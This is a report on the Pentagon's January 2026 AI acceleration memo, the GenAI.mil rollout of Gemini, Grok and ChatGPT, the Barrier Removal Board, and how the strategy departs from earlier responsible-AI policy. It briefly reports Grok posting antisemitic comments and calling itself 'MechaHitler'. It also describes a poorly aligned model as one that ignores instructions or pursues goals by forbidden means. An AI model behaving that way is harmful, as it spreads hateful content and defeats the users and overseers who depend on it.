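# The Pentagon's January 2026 AI Acceleration Strategy and the Arrival of Grok and Gemini on Military Networks

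## Before January 2026: the Pentagon's AI office, its networks and the launch of GenAI.mil

On 9 January 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a six-page memorandum, "Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War", ordering the American military to become an "AI-first" force. Three days later, at SpaceX's Starbase site in Texas, he said that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the military's AI website, that month, and that the leading AI models would soon run on every unclassified and classified military network. Grok became available on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026, for unclassified work only. Much of what the memo and the speech relied on was in place by the end of 2025: a central AI office, security grades for cloud services, contracts with four AI companies, and GenAI.mil itself, which then offered only one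 company's chatbot.

The Pentagon's legal name is the Department of Defense, and will remain so until Congress changes it. President Trump's executive order of 5 September 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), lets the department use "Department of War" as a secondary title in letters, public statements and other non-statutory documents. The House voted for the change on 22 July 2026 as part of its annual defense bill, according to AP's *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026). In late October the Pentagon's spokesman was still asking Congress to put the new name into law, as EconoTimes reported in *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put 'Department of War' Name Into Law*. "The Pentagon" refers to the department under either name.

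### The AI office and its move

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is responsible for AI work shared across the Pentagon. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, ordered its creation in December 2021 by merging several older bodies, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, created in 2018, and Maven, a program that began as an effort to have software identify objects in drone footage. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) lists the office's duties as leading strategy and policy for data and AI, building digital infrastructure for the rest of the department, removing internal obstacles, and spreading tools that have already worked. The office also does its own buying. This combination of powers was unusual because three different under secretaries normally oversee policy, research and procurement.

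For its first years the office answered directly to the deputy secretary, who runs the department from day to day. On 14 August 2025 the current deputy, Steve Feinberg, placed it under Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who is under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. DefenseScoop, which obtained the memo, reported in *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise* that Feinberg wanted to put one official in charge of AI strategy, development and deployment, and to settle who looks after the big data platforms and pays for them. He gave Michael 60 days to write an AI strategy for the whole department, and 120 days to propose a future for two of the CDAO's main systems, the data platform Advana and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and finding targets. The strategy was due on 13 October, almost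 three months before Hegseth signed the January memo.

Several people who had built the Pentagon's AI organization thought the move was a mistake. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Breaking Defense that taking an office away from the top leadership tells the force "This isn't a priority", whatever the intention (*Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'*, 2025). He also worried about the office's ties to the combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region and had been testing its tools. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) argued that research offices handle things that are not ready yet, and that AI tools placed there would have to pass through the ordinary budget and administrative process that had stalled them before. Their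 example was a CDAO-led command-and-control program that had a first working version in eighteen months and went into use worldwide six months later. Radha Plumb had run the CDAO herself, so she was in part defending her own record, but the Congressional Research Service also calls the move "an effective demotion" and points to a precedent. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, once reported to the same research chief. Senior officials said that this had impeded its influence, and Congress eventually required its director to report to the secretary.

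A defense official, however, promised that the change would add no layers of review, and one former official told Breaking Defense that it could be healthy if it meant AI was becoming a normal part of the department's business. The CDAO was also already in poor shape when Michael inherited it. Government auditors had faulted it for failing to define and identify the department's AI workforce, and many senior leaders and technical staff had left in the preceding months. Hegseth later put six innovation bodies, including the CDAO, under Michael's oversight. Mike Brown, a former director of the Defense Innovation Unit, made a broader case for that move, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that so many offices had sprung up that the result "became confusing" (*What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*).

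### Three networks and four Impact Levels

The military keeps information at different classification levels on separate networks. Email, file sharing and most office work run on NIPRNet, the unclassified network, which also gives staff a protected route to the public internet. SIPRNet carries information classified up to secret, and JWICS carries top-secret intelligence. Data pass between the three only through controlled transfer points, so a chatbot on NIPRNet can't help an analyst whose material is on SIPRNet unless a separate copy is installed there.

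The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) administers a separate scale for cloud services, the Impact Levels (IL). The levels in use are 2, 4, 5 and 6. DISA dropped 1 and 3 when it rewrote its rules, as FedScoop reported in *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*. Gemini is an example of a commercial product that has moved up the scale. The version that anyone can open in a browser has no Impact Level.

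IL2 covers information cleared for public release and some other unclassified material of low sensitivity. According to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, a service needs no further military controls at this level if it has passed the moderate grade of FedRAMP, the federal government's common civilian security review for cloud products.

IL4 covers controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but is protected by law or policy, such as medical records, personnel records and export-controlled technical data. IL5 covers the more sensitive part of that information, along with unclassified systems that matter to national security. Google meets both levels without separate buildings by using software to isolate part of its ordinary cloud. It keeps the data in the United States, encrypts it in storage and in transit, restricts technical support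 to vetted staff located in the country, and stops developers from using unapproved products. Google Cloud received IL5 approval in 2022, and its list of covered services includes the Gemini models.

IL6 covers information classified up to secret. Separation by software is no longer enough at this level, and the cloud must be dedicated and housed in facilities approved for classified work, according to STIG Viewer's copy of the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2024). Assessors start from FedRAMP's High baseline and add the Pentagon's own controls, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. A chatbot supplier therefore has to install the model on machines cut off from the public internet and bring in each new version through a controlled transfer. Features that depend on live web search stop working. The scale does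 not cover top-secret systems. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025) excludes missions above secret, which follow other rules, although officials and suppliers sometimes speak loosely of an "IL7".

DISA's approval at any level is provisional. It covers the cloud service, so each command doesn't have to repeat the whole review, but a particular system still needs an authorization to operate before anyone may switch it on. The team responsible for the system grades its data, then selects and installs the security controls for that grade. Assessors test the controls and record the weaknesses they find. A senior official reads the results and either accepts the remaining risk in writing, perhaps with conditions, or refuses. The authorization expires, usually within three years, and monitoring continues until then.

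The security controls protect data and systems but do not measure accuracy, so a model with full IL5 approval can still give wrong answers.

### The contracts of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the CDAO (2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the makers of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million on each. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out many-step tasks with little supervision) do part of the work staff now do. The office mentioned warfighting, intelligence and business uses but, as Albon (2025) noted, did not specify any missions. OpenAI had received its award a month before the others. The contract notice, quoted by DefenseScoop, described a prototype agreement with work due to finish in July 2026. Such agreements let the Pentagon bypass most of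 its usual procurement rules.

The July contracts paid for experiments with agents, while everyday access to chatbots came through other systems. The CDAO was already offering commercial models to the combatant commands and headquarters staff through an Army workspace built on a product called Ask Sage, and to other users through Advana and the Maven Smart System.

The contracts drew opposing criticisms. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, argued in the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that the Pentagon was treating commercial popularity as a substitute for testing. She accepted that some research contracts can do without a risk assessment, but not those meant for "critical national security challenges", where independent checks of a supplier's claims have long been a basic requirement.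 Plumb and Horowitz complained that the department was stuck in "experimentation mode" even where the tools had been shown to work. Both criticisms concern the contracts' prototype form, which let the Pentagon start quickly and put off deciding what evidence a model would need before people depended on it.

xAI used the occasion to launch a product line called Grok for Government. Days earlier, after an update, Grok had posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler".

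### Google's way back

Google had once withdrawn from this kind of work. In early 2018, employees found out that the company was supplying image-recognition software to Project Maven. Several thousand signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and some resigned. That June, Google said it would let the contract lapse in 2019, and Pichai published AI principles promising that the company would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

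The principles left other military work open, and Google pursued it. In December 2022 it became one of four suppliers on the Pentagon's main cloud contract. On 4 February 2025 it deleted the principles' list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in a company blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. The new text no longer rules out weapons, though it commits Google to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

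Google could probably have supplied the Pentagon with an office chatbot under the 2018 wording too. The deletion matters more for possible later work, because the July 2025 contract covered warfighting as well as administration.

### GenAI.mil opens with Gemini

Staff who logged in on 9 December 2025 found a pop-up window with the line "I want YOU to use AI". It advertised GenAI.mil, a website giving them access to commercial AI models, beginning with a version of Google's chatbot called Gemini for Government. A senior official in one Army office told DefenseScoop, for *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, that some people there wondered whether an adversary had broken into their computers. An email from Hegseth and posters in the Pentagon's corridors confirmed that the window was genuine. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) reproduces the email, in which Hegseth wrote,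 "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day". He told every member of the department to start using GenAI.mil immediately.

The War Department (2025) announced that AI had reached every desktop in the Pentagon and at American installations around the world. Michael spoke of three million employees, service members and contractors. But access required a military identity card and a computer on the unclassified network, and the tool was approved only up to IL5, so staff could enter controlled unclassified information but nothing secret. Michael said at the launch that models would go on to higher classification levels, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025); he gave no date.

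Google Cloud (2025) suggested uses for Gemini such as summarizing policy handbooks, drawing up compliance checklists, pulling key terms out of contract documents and drafting risk assessments for operational planning. It said it would never train its public models on the Pentagon's data. Judging by what they told DefenseScoop, the first users mostly used Gemini for paperwork, including award nominations, emails, performance reviews and orders. An infantry corporal wrote his company's standard procedures with its help and said the draft covered points he had not considered, though he warned that everything needed checking. A reservist got usable 60-day training plans, but they lacked the proper doctrinal terms and contained some generic filler. One senior Army official rated Gemini among the best models the military had given him.

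Others were annoyed. The Pentagon had advertised free training, and Lopez mentions an online course, but several users said they had received no real instruction beyond a ban on uploading personal data. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force decided not to use the tool until someone told him which tasks it was for. A defense official with experience of the military's earlier chatbots said people were "furious" that GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT, an older tool that the department was shutting down.

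The same official raised a more technical objection. Gemini for Government uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up relevant documents and passes them to the model before it answers, and it can check answers against Google Search. The War Department presented this as a strong protection against hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with confidence. But the official said that the tool drew by default on stored web pages, whereas earlier military systems had relied on collections that users assembled themselves. The official called this default "catastrophic for accuracy in any context" and said that people whose work needs verifiable sources do not want a model drawing on uncontrolled ones. A setting turns it off, but an untrained user would not know to look for it. Retrieval tends to reduce invented answers, but it also makes their accuracy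 depend on the pages retrieved, and neither the Pentagon nor Google published test results that would show which effect was larger here. Google sent DefenseScoop a document on how it selects pages but did not answer the specific questions.

These are the impressions of a few people, most of them anonymous, in the first days of a new system, but they are relevant to the argument about the CDAO's move. Within four months of the reorganization, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a team in Michael's directorate, had made a commercial model available to most of the department. That does not fit the paralysis that Plumb and Horowitz feared. But this was the easy case, because the model was an existing product, used for office work, on a cloud that had held the necessary approval since 2022.

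A menu on the site listed Grok, ChatGPT and Claude as coming soon. Grok and ChatGPT arrived together the following summer, as Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Meanwhile, use of Gemini grew quickly. On 2 February 2026 a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that there had been 1.1 million unique users, more than a third of those with access, and five of the six military services had by then named GenAI.mil as their preferred AI platform, according to the report quoted in *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* (2026) on Chuck Hill's CG Blog. The count of unique users would include people who opened the site once because Hegseth had told them to, as well as people who worked with it every day.

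## 9 January 2026: what the strategy memo orders

Hegseth addressed the January memo to the Pentagon's senior leaders, the combatant commanders and the heads of the defense agencies. The Department of War (2026) published the six-page memo but kept an annex classified. Much of the text is exhortation, but it also contains orders, most of which name a responsible office and many of which include a date. The CDAO receives the most orders. Its main task for fiscal year 2026 is to support seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil. Andrew Mapes, a CDAO official, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the strategy had refocused the office's staff. He also said that the move under Michael sent "strong signals to the department" that AI was a priority, though critics had predicted it would signal the opposite.

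Hegseth opened by quoting Executive Order 14179, in which President Trump made American dominance in AI a national policy. He described his orders as aligned with the AI Action Plan, the White House's list of recommended policies from July 2025. The Department of War's press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, goes further and calls the strategy "Mandated by President Trump", which is only loosely true. Neither presidential document required the Pentagon to start these seven projects, deploy new models within 30 days or create a board that waives rules. Hegseth issued those orders on his own authority over the department, so he or a successor can change them with another memo.

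More direct presidential backing came on 5 June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". It also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they could quickly adopt new models from several suppliers.

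### Who must do what, and by when

The calendar dates below count from 9 January.

| Deadline | Who | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days after each refusal | Any office that denies the CDAO data | Justify the refusal to Michael, who resolves it or takes it to the deputy secretary |
| 30 days after a model's public release | CDAO, with suppliers | Be able to deploy the new model |
| 30 days (8 February 2026) | Every military department, combatant command, defense agency and field activity | Choose at least three projects to follow the seven pace-setting ones |
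| 30 days (8 February) | Each service chief and combatant commander | Appoint an AI Integration Lead |
| 30 days (8 February) | Military departments and other components | Give the CDAO their current data catalogs |
| 60 days (10 March) | Every component | Send the under secretary for personnel a plan for hiring and developing AI staff; the under secretary has 30 more days to approve, reject or change it |
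| 90 days (9 April) | CDAO | Set benchmarks for model objectivity |
| 180 days (8 July) | Under secretary for acquisition | Put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services |
| Six months (9 July) | Leaders of the seven projects | Have intended users give a first demonstration |
| Monthly | Project leaders and CDAO | Show progress to the deputy secretary and Michael, with figures on speed |
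| Monthly | Barrier Removal Board | Waive internal rules or pass obstacles upward |
| Quarterly | A senior official of the Joint Staff | Report to Hegseth on how the services are building AI into their plans for fighting |

Hegseth relied on reports to his deputy and on competition to enforce the deadlines, and set no penalty for missing one. The CDAO is to rank the follow-on projects by speed and impact, and each of the seven main projects has one named leader who answers for it. He also applied financial pressure, through the usage figures and the review of exercises described below.

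The six-month deadline has the clearest public record. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) reported in August, in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, that the Pentagon had missed it and had said nothing about the projects' status.

There is no public confirmation that everyone delivered the lists of follow-on projects, AI leads, hiring plans and quarterly reports on time. These are internal papers, so the lack of confirmation does not prove that anyone was late. Some organizations have publicly taken up the strategy. On 20 April the Department of the Air Force released data and AI strategies that it described as directly aligned with the Pentagon's, in *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command held an AI summit that matched its work to the pace-setting projects. Neither announcement shows whether the February deadlines were met.

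### New models within 30 days of release

Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He ordered the CDAO to agree a delivery schedule with suppliers "that enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for buying models. Those 30 days have to cover the supplier's preparation of a military version, the security approval and, on a classified network, the controlled transfer.

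The order obliges the CDAO to make it possible to adopt frontier models within 30 days, but a commander may still decline a new model. Many summaries describe the order more broadly, including Kane and Chaudhry's, which presents adoption itself as a requirement. Hegseth did not say which companies' models count as "the latest", or whether a model satisfies the rule if it reaches the unclassified network in 30 days but the secret one a year later. A supplier that cannot deliver quickly risks losing the next contract.

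Thirty days would be much faster than past practice. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) compares it with the 18 months Microsoft needed to bring OpenAI's GPT-4 to its top-secret government cloud. The closest public evidence since January is discouraging. Grok and ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil on 31 August, an integration that *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) called long-anticipated. ChatGPT arrived only "after months of security testing", according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). But both came from suppliers new to the site, and an update to an already approved product should take less time. Only a record of such updates on each network would show whether the CDAO has met the rule.

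Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, called 30 days "an extraordinary pace" for a department that had spent years building its testing system (Kirkland, *Professor*, 2026). She expected contractors to face pressure to shorten their schedules and asked which testing and documentation standards would remain in place.

Kane and Chaudhry think that rushed evaluation would defeat the rule's purpose, because users learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has mapped the ways it fails. They also warn that users may do the opposite and trust fluent answers with precise coordinates more than they should. As evidence that models can be unreliable, they cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those models are now old, and part of Hegseth's case is that newer ones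 make fewer mistakes, so keeping an outdated model in service also means accepting more errors. But a targeting officer can't tell from a better average score where the new model fails, so it still needs testing on military tasks.

Quick replacement also depends on how the Pentagon builds the systems around the model. Hegseth ordered program managers who buy AI to insist on modular open architectures, in which parts connect through documented interfaces. The documentation must be good enough for another company to replace a part without help from the prime contractor, the firm that runs the program. Forecast International says this continues existing policy. The requirement raises concerns about trade secrets for suppliers, and Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) advises them to work out which interfaces they can open while protecting their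 models.

### Funding what people use

The CDAO has to design two sets of measurements. The first covers speed, which the memo divides into "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time" without defining either. Hegseth gave the office 30 days for the velocity measures in his Starbase speech, as Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, but the written order sets no deadline. The second set covers how much people use each AI system and how it affects their missions. The Pentagon is to base its decisions about which systems get more money and which it retires "principally" on these usage and impact figures. Neither set has a public version.

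Software companies decide which products to keep in a similar way, and the approach has obvious appeal in a department that has often kept paying for tools few people wanted. But usage is much easier to count than mission impact, and military superiors can order people to use a tool. High usage of GenAI.mil after Hegseth's December email would therefore partly reflect obedience.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* complains that success now depends on the rate of adoption rather than "reliability or performance". This overlooks the mission-impact figures, although Hegseth did not ask for error rates to be measured. Robert Keisler, who directs data science and AI at a Navy engineering center, raised a similar concern at a conference in February, saying that the military does "AI for AI's sake" and should settle its measures of effectiveness and performance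 before it approves a use (MeriTalk, 2026).

The memo also uses funding to enforce its order to bring AI into training. The AI Integration Lead in each service and combatant command works with the CDAO and is responsible for developing AI tools alongside new ways of fighting, so that units do not simply add software to old tactics. The CDAO writes criteria for good experiments. If an exercise or experiment does not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems, the director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, the Pentagon's in-house budget analyst, reviews its funding. The review may lead to a cut, but a cut is not automatic. This gives commanders a reason to include even a poor system, since they have to defend their budget only if they leave AI out. The effect will depend largely on how strictly the analysts interpret "meaningfully".

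### Computing, staff and money

The orders on computing are the least specific in the memo. Hegseth promised "substantial resources" for computing capacity, from data centers to equipment in the field. He also promised technical standards, agreed with other agencies, for new secure data centers. He gave no dollar amount, number of sites or completion date. At Starbase he added that Trump had directed the government to build data centers on military land. NSPM-11 later gave White House officials 90 days to work with the Pentagon and others to produce a plan for giving the national security agencies enough computing power.

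He ordered the whole department to hire technical staff faster by using its special hiring and pay authorities and new recruitment programs from the government's personnel office. The best known of these programs is Tech Force, which recruits technologists from industry and academia. A component that wants AI specialists can therefore start with powers it already holds, but the under secretary for personnel must still approve its plan.

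The memo names sources of money but no amounts, so nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how much new money the strategy brought. The first source is the services' existing AI funding. Hegseth added money from the One Big Beautiful Bill, the large tax and spending law of 2025, and more freedom to use the Joint Acceleration Reserve, which he described as a "budget withhold", or money that leaders hold back to allocate later. GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Memo Creates Unified Tech Enterprise for Acquisition Modernization* describes the reserve as support for promising technology. Hegseth also hoped to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into American AI.

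### The two companion memos

Two other memos carry the same date. Deputy Secretary Feinberg issued one (Lee, Barna and colleagues, 2026, *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). It deals with Advana, the data platform whose future he had asked Michael to settle by December 2025. The Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026) splits the program among three teams. The first builds a War Data Platform that gives AI agents and other software a standard way to access the department's data. The second supports the Pentagon's attempt to pass a full financial audit for fiscal year 2028. The third reviews Advana's remaining applications and moves the useful ones to the new platform.

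Feinberg separately gave the CDAO 30 days to assign more staff to the audit work, 60 to plan the new platform and review every existing application, and 120 to write formal requirements. He also required a progress report every 45 days. In June the CDAO (2026) announced that it was moving GAMECHANGER, a search tool for Pentagon policies, from the War Data Platform to GenAI.mil, and cited the January memos as the reason.

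Reorganizing Advana would not by itself fix the platform's existing weaknesses. The Department of War Inspector General (2026) reported in May that the CDAO had connected Advana to 78 of 387 source systems without first making data-sharing agreements. It had also granted privileged access to 26 of the 29 users who held it without accurate and complete request forms.

Hegseth himself signed the other companion memo, the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026). It makes Michael the Pentagon's only chief technology officer and replaces three coordinating bodies with a CTO Action Group that he chairs. It gave the Army, Navy and Air Force departments 90 days to brief him on how they would organize their laboratories and innovation offices. Michael had 180 days to review the six innovation bodies he oversees, including the CDAO,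 and must repeat the review every year. Starting with the fiscal 2028 budget, the officials who manage groups of weapons programs must set aside money for inserting new technology quickly.

Jacob Glassman, a senior science official in the department, called this memo "a godsend" that had given the department focus, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *'Godsend' Memo Streamlines Innovation at War Department*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he wanted to see whether the CDAO would concentrate on data and let the services build AI into their own systems, or fall back into running separate AI programs.

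### The Barrier Removal Board

Hegseth told Michael to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly, can "waive non-statutory requirements", and passes whatever it cannot fix to higher officials. He listed the "blockers" he wanted gone: obstacles to data sharing, authorizations to operate, testing and certification, contracting, hiring, and any other policy that slows experiments and fielding. At Starbase, Hegseth called the board a "barrier removal SWAT team" and said that such barriers now counted as "operational risks".

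A non-statutory requirement is a rule that no act of Congress imposes. Many of the Pentagon's directives, instructions and forms fall into this category. The law obliges the department to protect its information systems, for example, but many of the steps in an authorization to operate come from internal instructions, so the board could shorten or skip them. Hegseth also ordered reciprocity, a less drastic option in which one command accepts another's security approval instead of repeating the work. The written limit on the board's power mentions only statutes, but the President's orders, including the testing requirements in NSPM-11, must also bind it, because Hegseth cannot give the board a power he lacks himself.

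Congress has been adding rules that the board cannot set aside. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Section 1512 required a review of how the department secures its AI systems, with findings due by 31 August, according to *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. Section 1513 calls for a security framework for certain AI systems, and section 1533 for a team to develop frameworks covering, among other things, ethical principles in AI procurement. Lee and colleagues expect the Pentagon to meet such duties in a way that favors speed and few restrictions. The department has a good deal of freedom over how strict the resulting frameworks are.

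Tillipman objects that Hegseth mentioned no compensating controls, the substitute precautions an organization normally adopts when it sets a rule aside. For instance, if the board waived a test before deployment, it could require closer monitoring afterwards. The design also creates a conflict of interest. Michael has to deliver AI quickly, oversees the office that reports on how quickly he does so, and runs the board that can remove checks on the AI. The Test Resource Management Center, which manages the Pentagon's testing resources, is also in his group of organizations.

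Little is known about how the board has used its power. Kane and Chaudhry credit it with starting the acceleration effort and consider the removal of many internal barriers long overdue, but they name no particular waiver. There is no public list of waivers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board has mostly cut duplicate paperwork or has excused systems from tests that would have found faults.

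### "Imperfect alignment"

Critics have objected particularly to a sentence in the memo in which Hegseth told the department to assume that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a model's behavior matches what its developers or users intend. A poorly aligned model might ignore an instruction or pursue a goal by means its users would forbid. In Pentagon writing, the word more often means agreement among offices, plans and budgets.

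Hegseth does not say which he meant. Elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" and "aligns" only for agreement with policy, and the neighboring sentences are about learning speed and adoption rates. This favors the bureaucratic reading, that offices should act before everyone has agreed. But because this is an AI strategy, readers who know the field will naturally take the sentence as permission to deploy models that do not always behave as intended. The choice between the readings matters less than it seems, because Hegseth accepts more technical risk either way. Two paragraphs later, he lists testing and certification among the blockers and asks officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

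*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) treats the sentence as part of a "speed first" approach that turns governance requirements into obstacles. Inkstick quotes it as evidence that the Pentagon now regards delay and procedural safeguards as liabilities. Neither tries to establish which kind of alignment Hegseth meant.

Officials who had to carry out the strategy discussed the same trade-off more cautiously, but they did not interpret the sentence itself. At the February conference that MeriTalk covered, Tomer Atzili, who leads frontier AI work in the Navy department's information office, said the military had long studied the "risk of action" and neglected the "risk of inaction". He also wanted models tested continuously for misalignment and data tampering. Daniel Corbin, a Marine Corps technical director, said the department might accept greater risk to meet Hegseth's mandate,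 but he still had to ask what one new system could do to the whole network. His team was putting AI through the same security certification as other software. Gaurang Dave of Marine Corps Systems Command added that authorization is "not a finish line", because the systems keep changing after approval.

NSPM-11 leaves less room for the permissive reading. It requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for this assurance work, provides no money for it, and requires new models to be deployed within a month. The public text contains no one-month rule, and it does assign part of the work. The Pentagon, acting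 through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had to send the White House standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. Kane and Chaudhry are right about the money, since the memorandum makes its orders subject to whatever funds Congress has provided.

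## How the strategy departs from earlier Pentagon AI strategies

Pentagon leaders had called for faster AI adoption since 2018, and much of what Hegseth wanted in January 2026 also appears in earlier documents. He differed mainly in his methods (deadlines, waivers and funding tied to use) and in what he meant by "responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its work on making military AI safe and trustworthy. He cancelled none of the earlier documents by name. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found much of the older responsible AI program unfinished, but many of the problems it described began before Hegseth signed the January memo.

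### The earlier documents

The deputy secretary approved the Pentagon's first AI strategy in June 2018. It was classified, and an unclassified summary followed in February 2019, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019). In the summary, the Department of Defense promised "urgency, scale, and unity of effort" and warned that failure to adopt AI would leave the country with irrelevant weapons and weaker alliances. It expected the best ideas to come from users in the field, far from central offices, and wanted to "democratize access to AI", using the same verb Hegseth later used for GenAI.mil.

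The 2018 summary was more cautious than the January memo about the risks of AI. It warned that new technology brings "new forms of brittleness and error" into complex work. It promised research into AI that has fewer accidents and can explain its decisions, and it listed reducing civilian casualties as one use of AI. The January memo has no comparable passages.

The 2018 strategy also promised a set of ethical principles, and the defense secretary adopted five in February 2020:

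- Responsible: people exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for what AI does.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: staff understand the technology well enough, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: each system has defined uses, and testers check its safety and effectiveness within them throughout its life.
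- Governable: people can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off.

In May 2021 the deputy secretary set out six "tenets" for putting the principles into practice, covering areas such as governance, users' trust, purchasing and staff. The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of 2022 divided that work into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned them to offices across the department. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the October 2026 review, explains the pathway's reasoning that people hesitate to use systems they do not trust, so showing that AI is safe should speed up its adoption, not slow it. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, notes that the pathway called responsible AI a "force multiplier" and rejected the idea that an ethics review before purchase would be enough.

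The CDAO issued the Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy in November 2023. GAO noted that it "builds upon and supersedes" the 2018 strategy, so the 2018 strategy was no longer in force when Hegseth took office. The 2023 strategy put good data first, on the theory that analysis and AI can be no better than the data they use. It also called for removing policy barriers and strengthening governance.

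| | 2018 strategy | 2020 principles and 2022 pathway | 2023 strategy | January 2026 memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Adopt AI faster, in a "human-centered manner" | Make AI trustworthy so that people adopt it sooner | Make better and faster decisions with data and AI | Build an "AI-first" force that dominates its rivals |
| Risk | Take calculated risks; fail early and on a small scale | Consider risks at every stage of a system's life | Move quickly within responsible security procedures | Treat delay as the greater danger; weigh risks as in wartime |
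| Testing | Develop new methods of testing AI | Test within defined uses; monitor after deployment | Track performance and monitor systems | Remove testing "blockers"; learn from constant field experiments |
| Ethics | Write principles with outside advice | Five principles, six tenets | Support responsible AI through data governance | No mention of the principles; "responsible AI" redefined |
| Data | Shared data and reusable tools | Data sources open to audit | Better quality and governance across the department | Updated catalogs; CDAO may order data released |
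| Suppliers | Industry, universities, allies, open-source developers | Take care throughout the buying process | Adopt commercial technology quickly | Newest models, replaceable parts, no limits on lawful use |
| Enforcement | Central office coordinates; no deadlines in the public summary | Tasks assigned to offices; a council coordinates | Components proceed according to their own maturity and missions | Deadlines, monthly reports, waivers, funding based on use and impact |

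### What continued and what changed

Even a hostile early article, Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), found that the memo had much in common with the 2023 strategy, including the wish to adopt commercial AI quickly. The memo's orders on data go back further, to a May 2021 memorandum cited by Hegseth, "Creating Data Advantage", which had already required the services to keep data catalogs. He had to repeat the order nearly five years later, which suggests that many of them had not fully complied.

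Courtney, a Navy engineering officer writing in his own name, calls the memo "a complete shift from principles to timelines", which is a fair description of its methods. The 2023 strategy let each component move at a pace suited to its maturity, whereas Hegseth gave them all the same dates and created a board that can waive internal rules. The 2018 strategy called for daily experiments, user feedback and measured results, but its public summary did not make a system's funding depend on them. Hegseth also ordered that usage and mission impact largely decide which systems continue.

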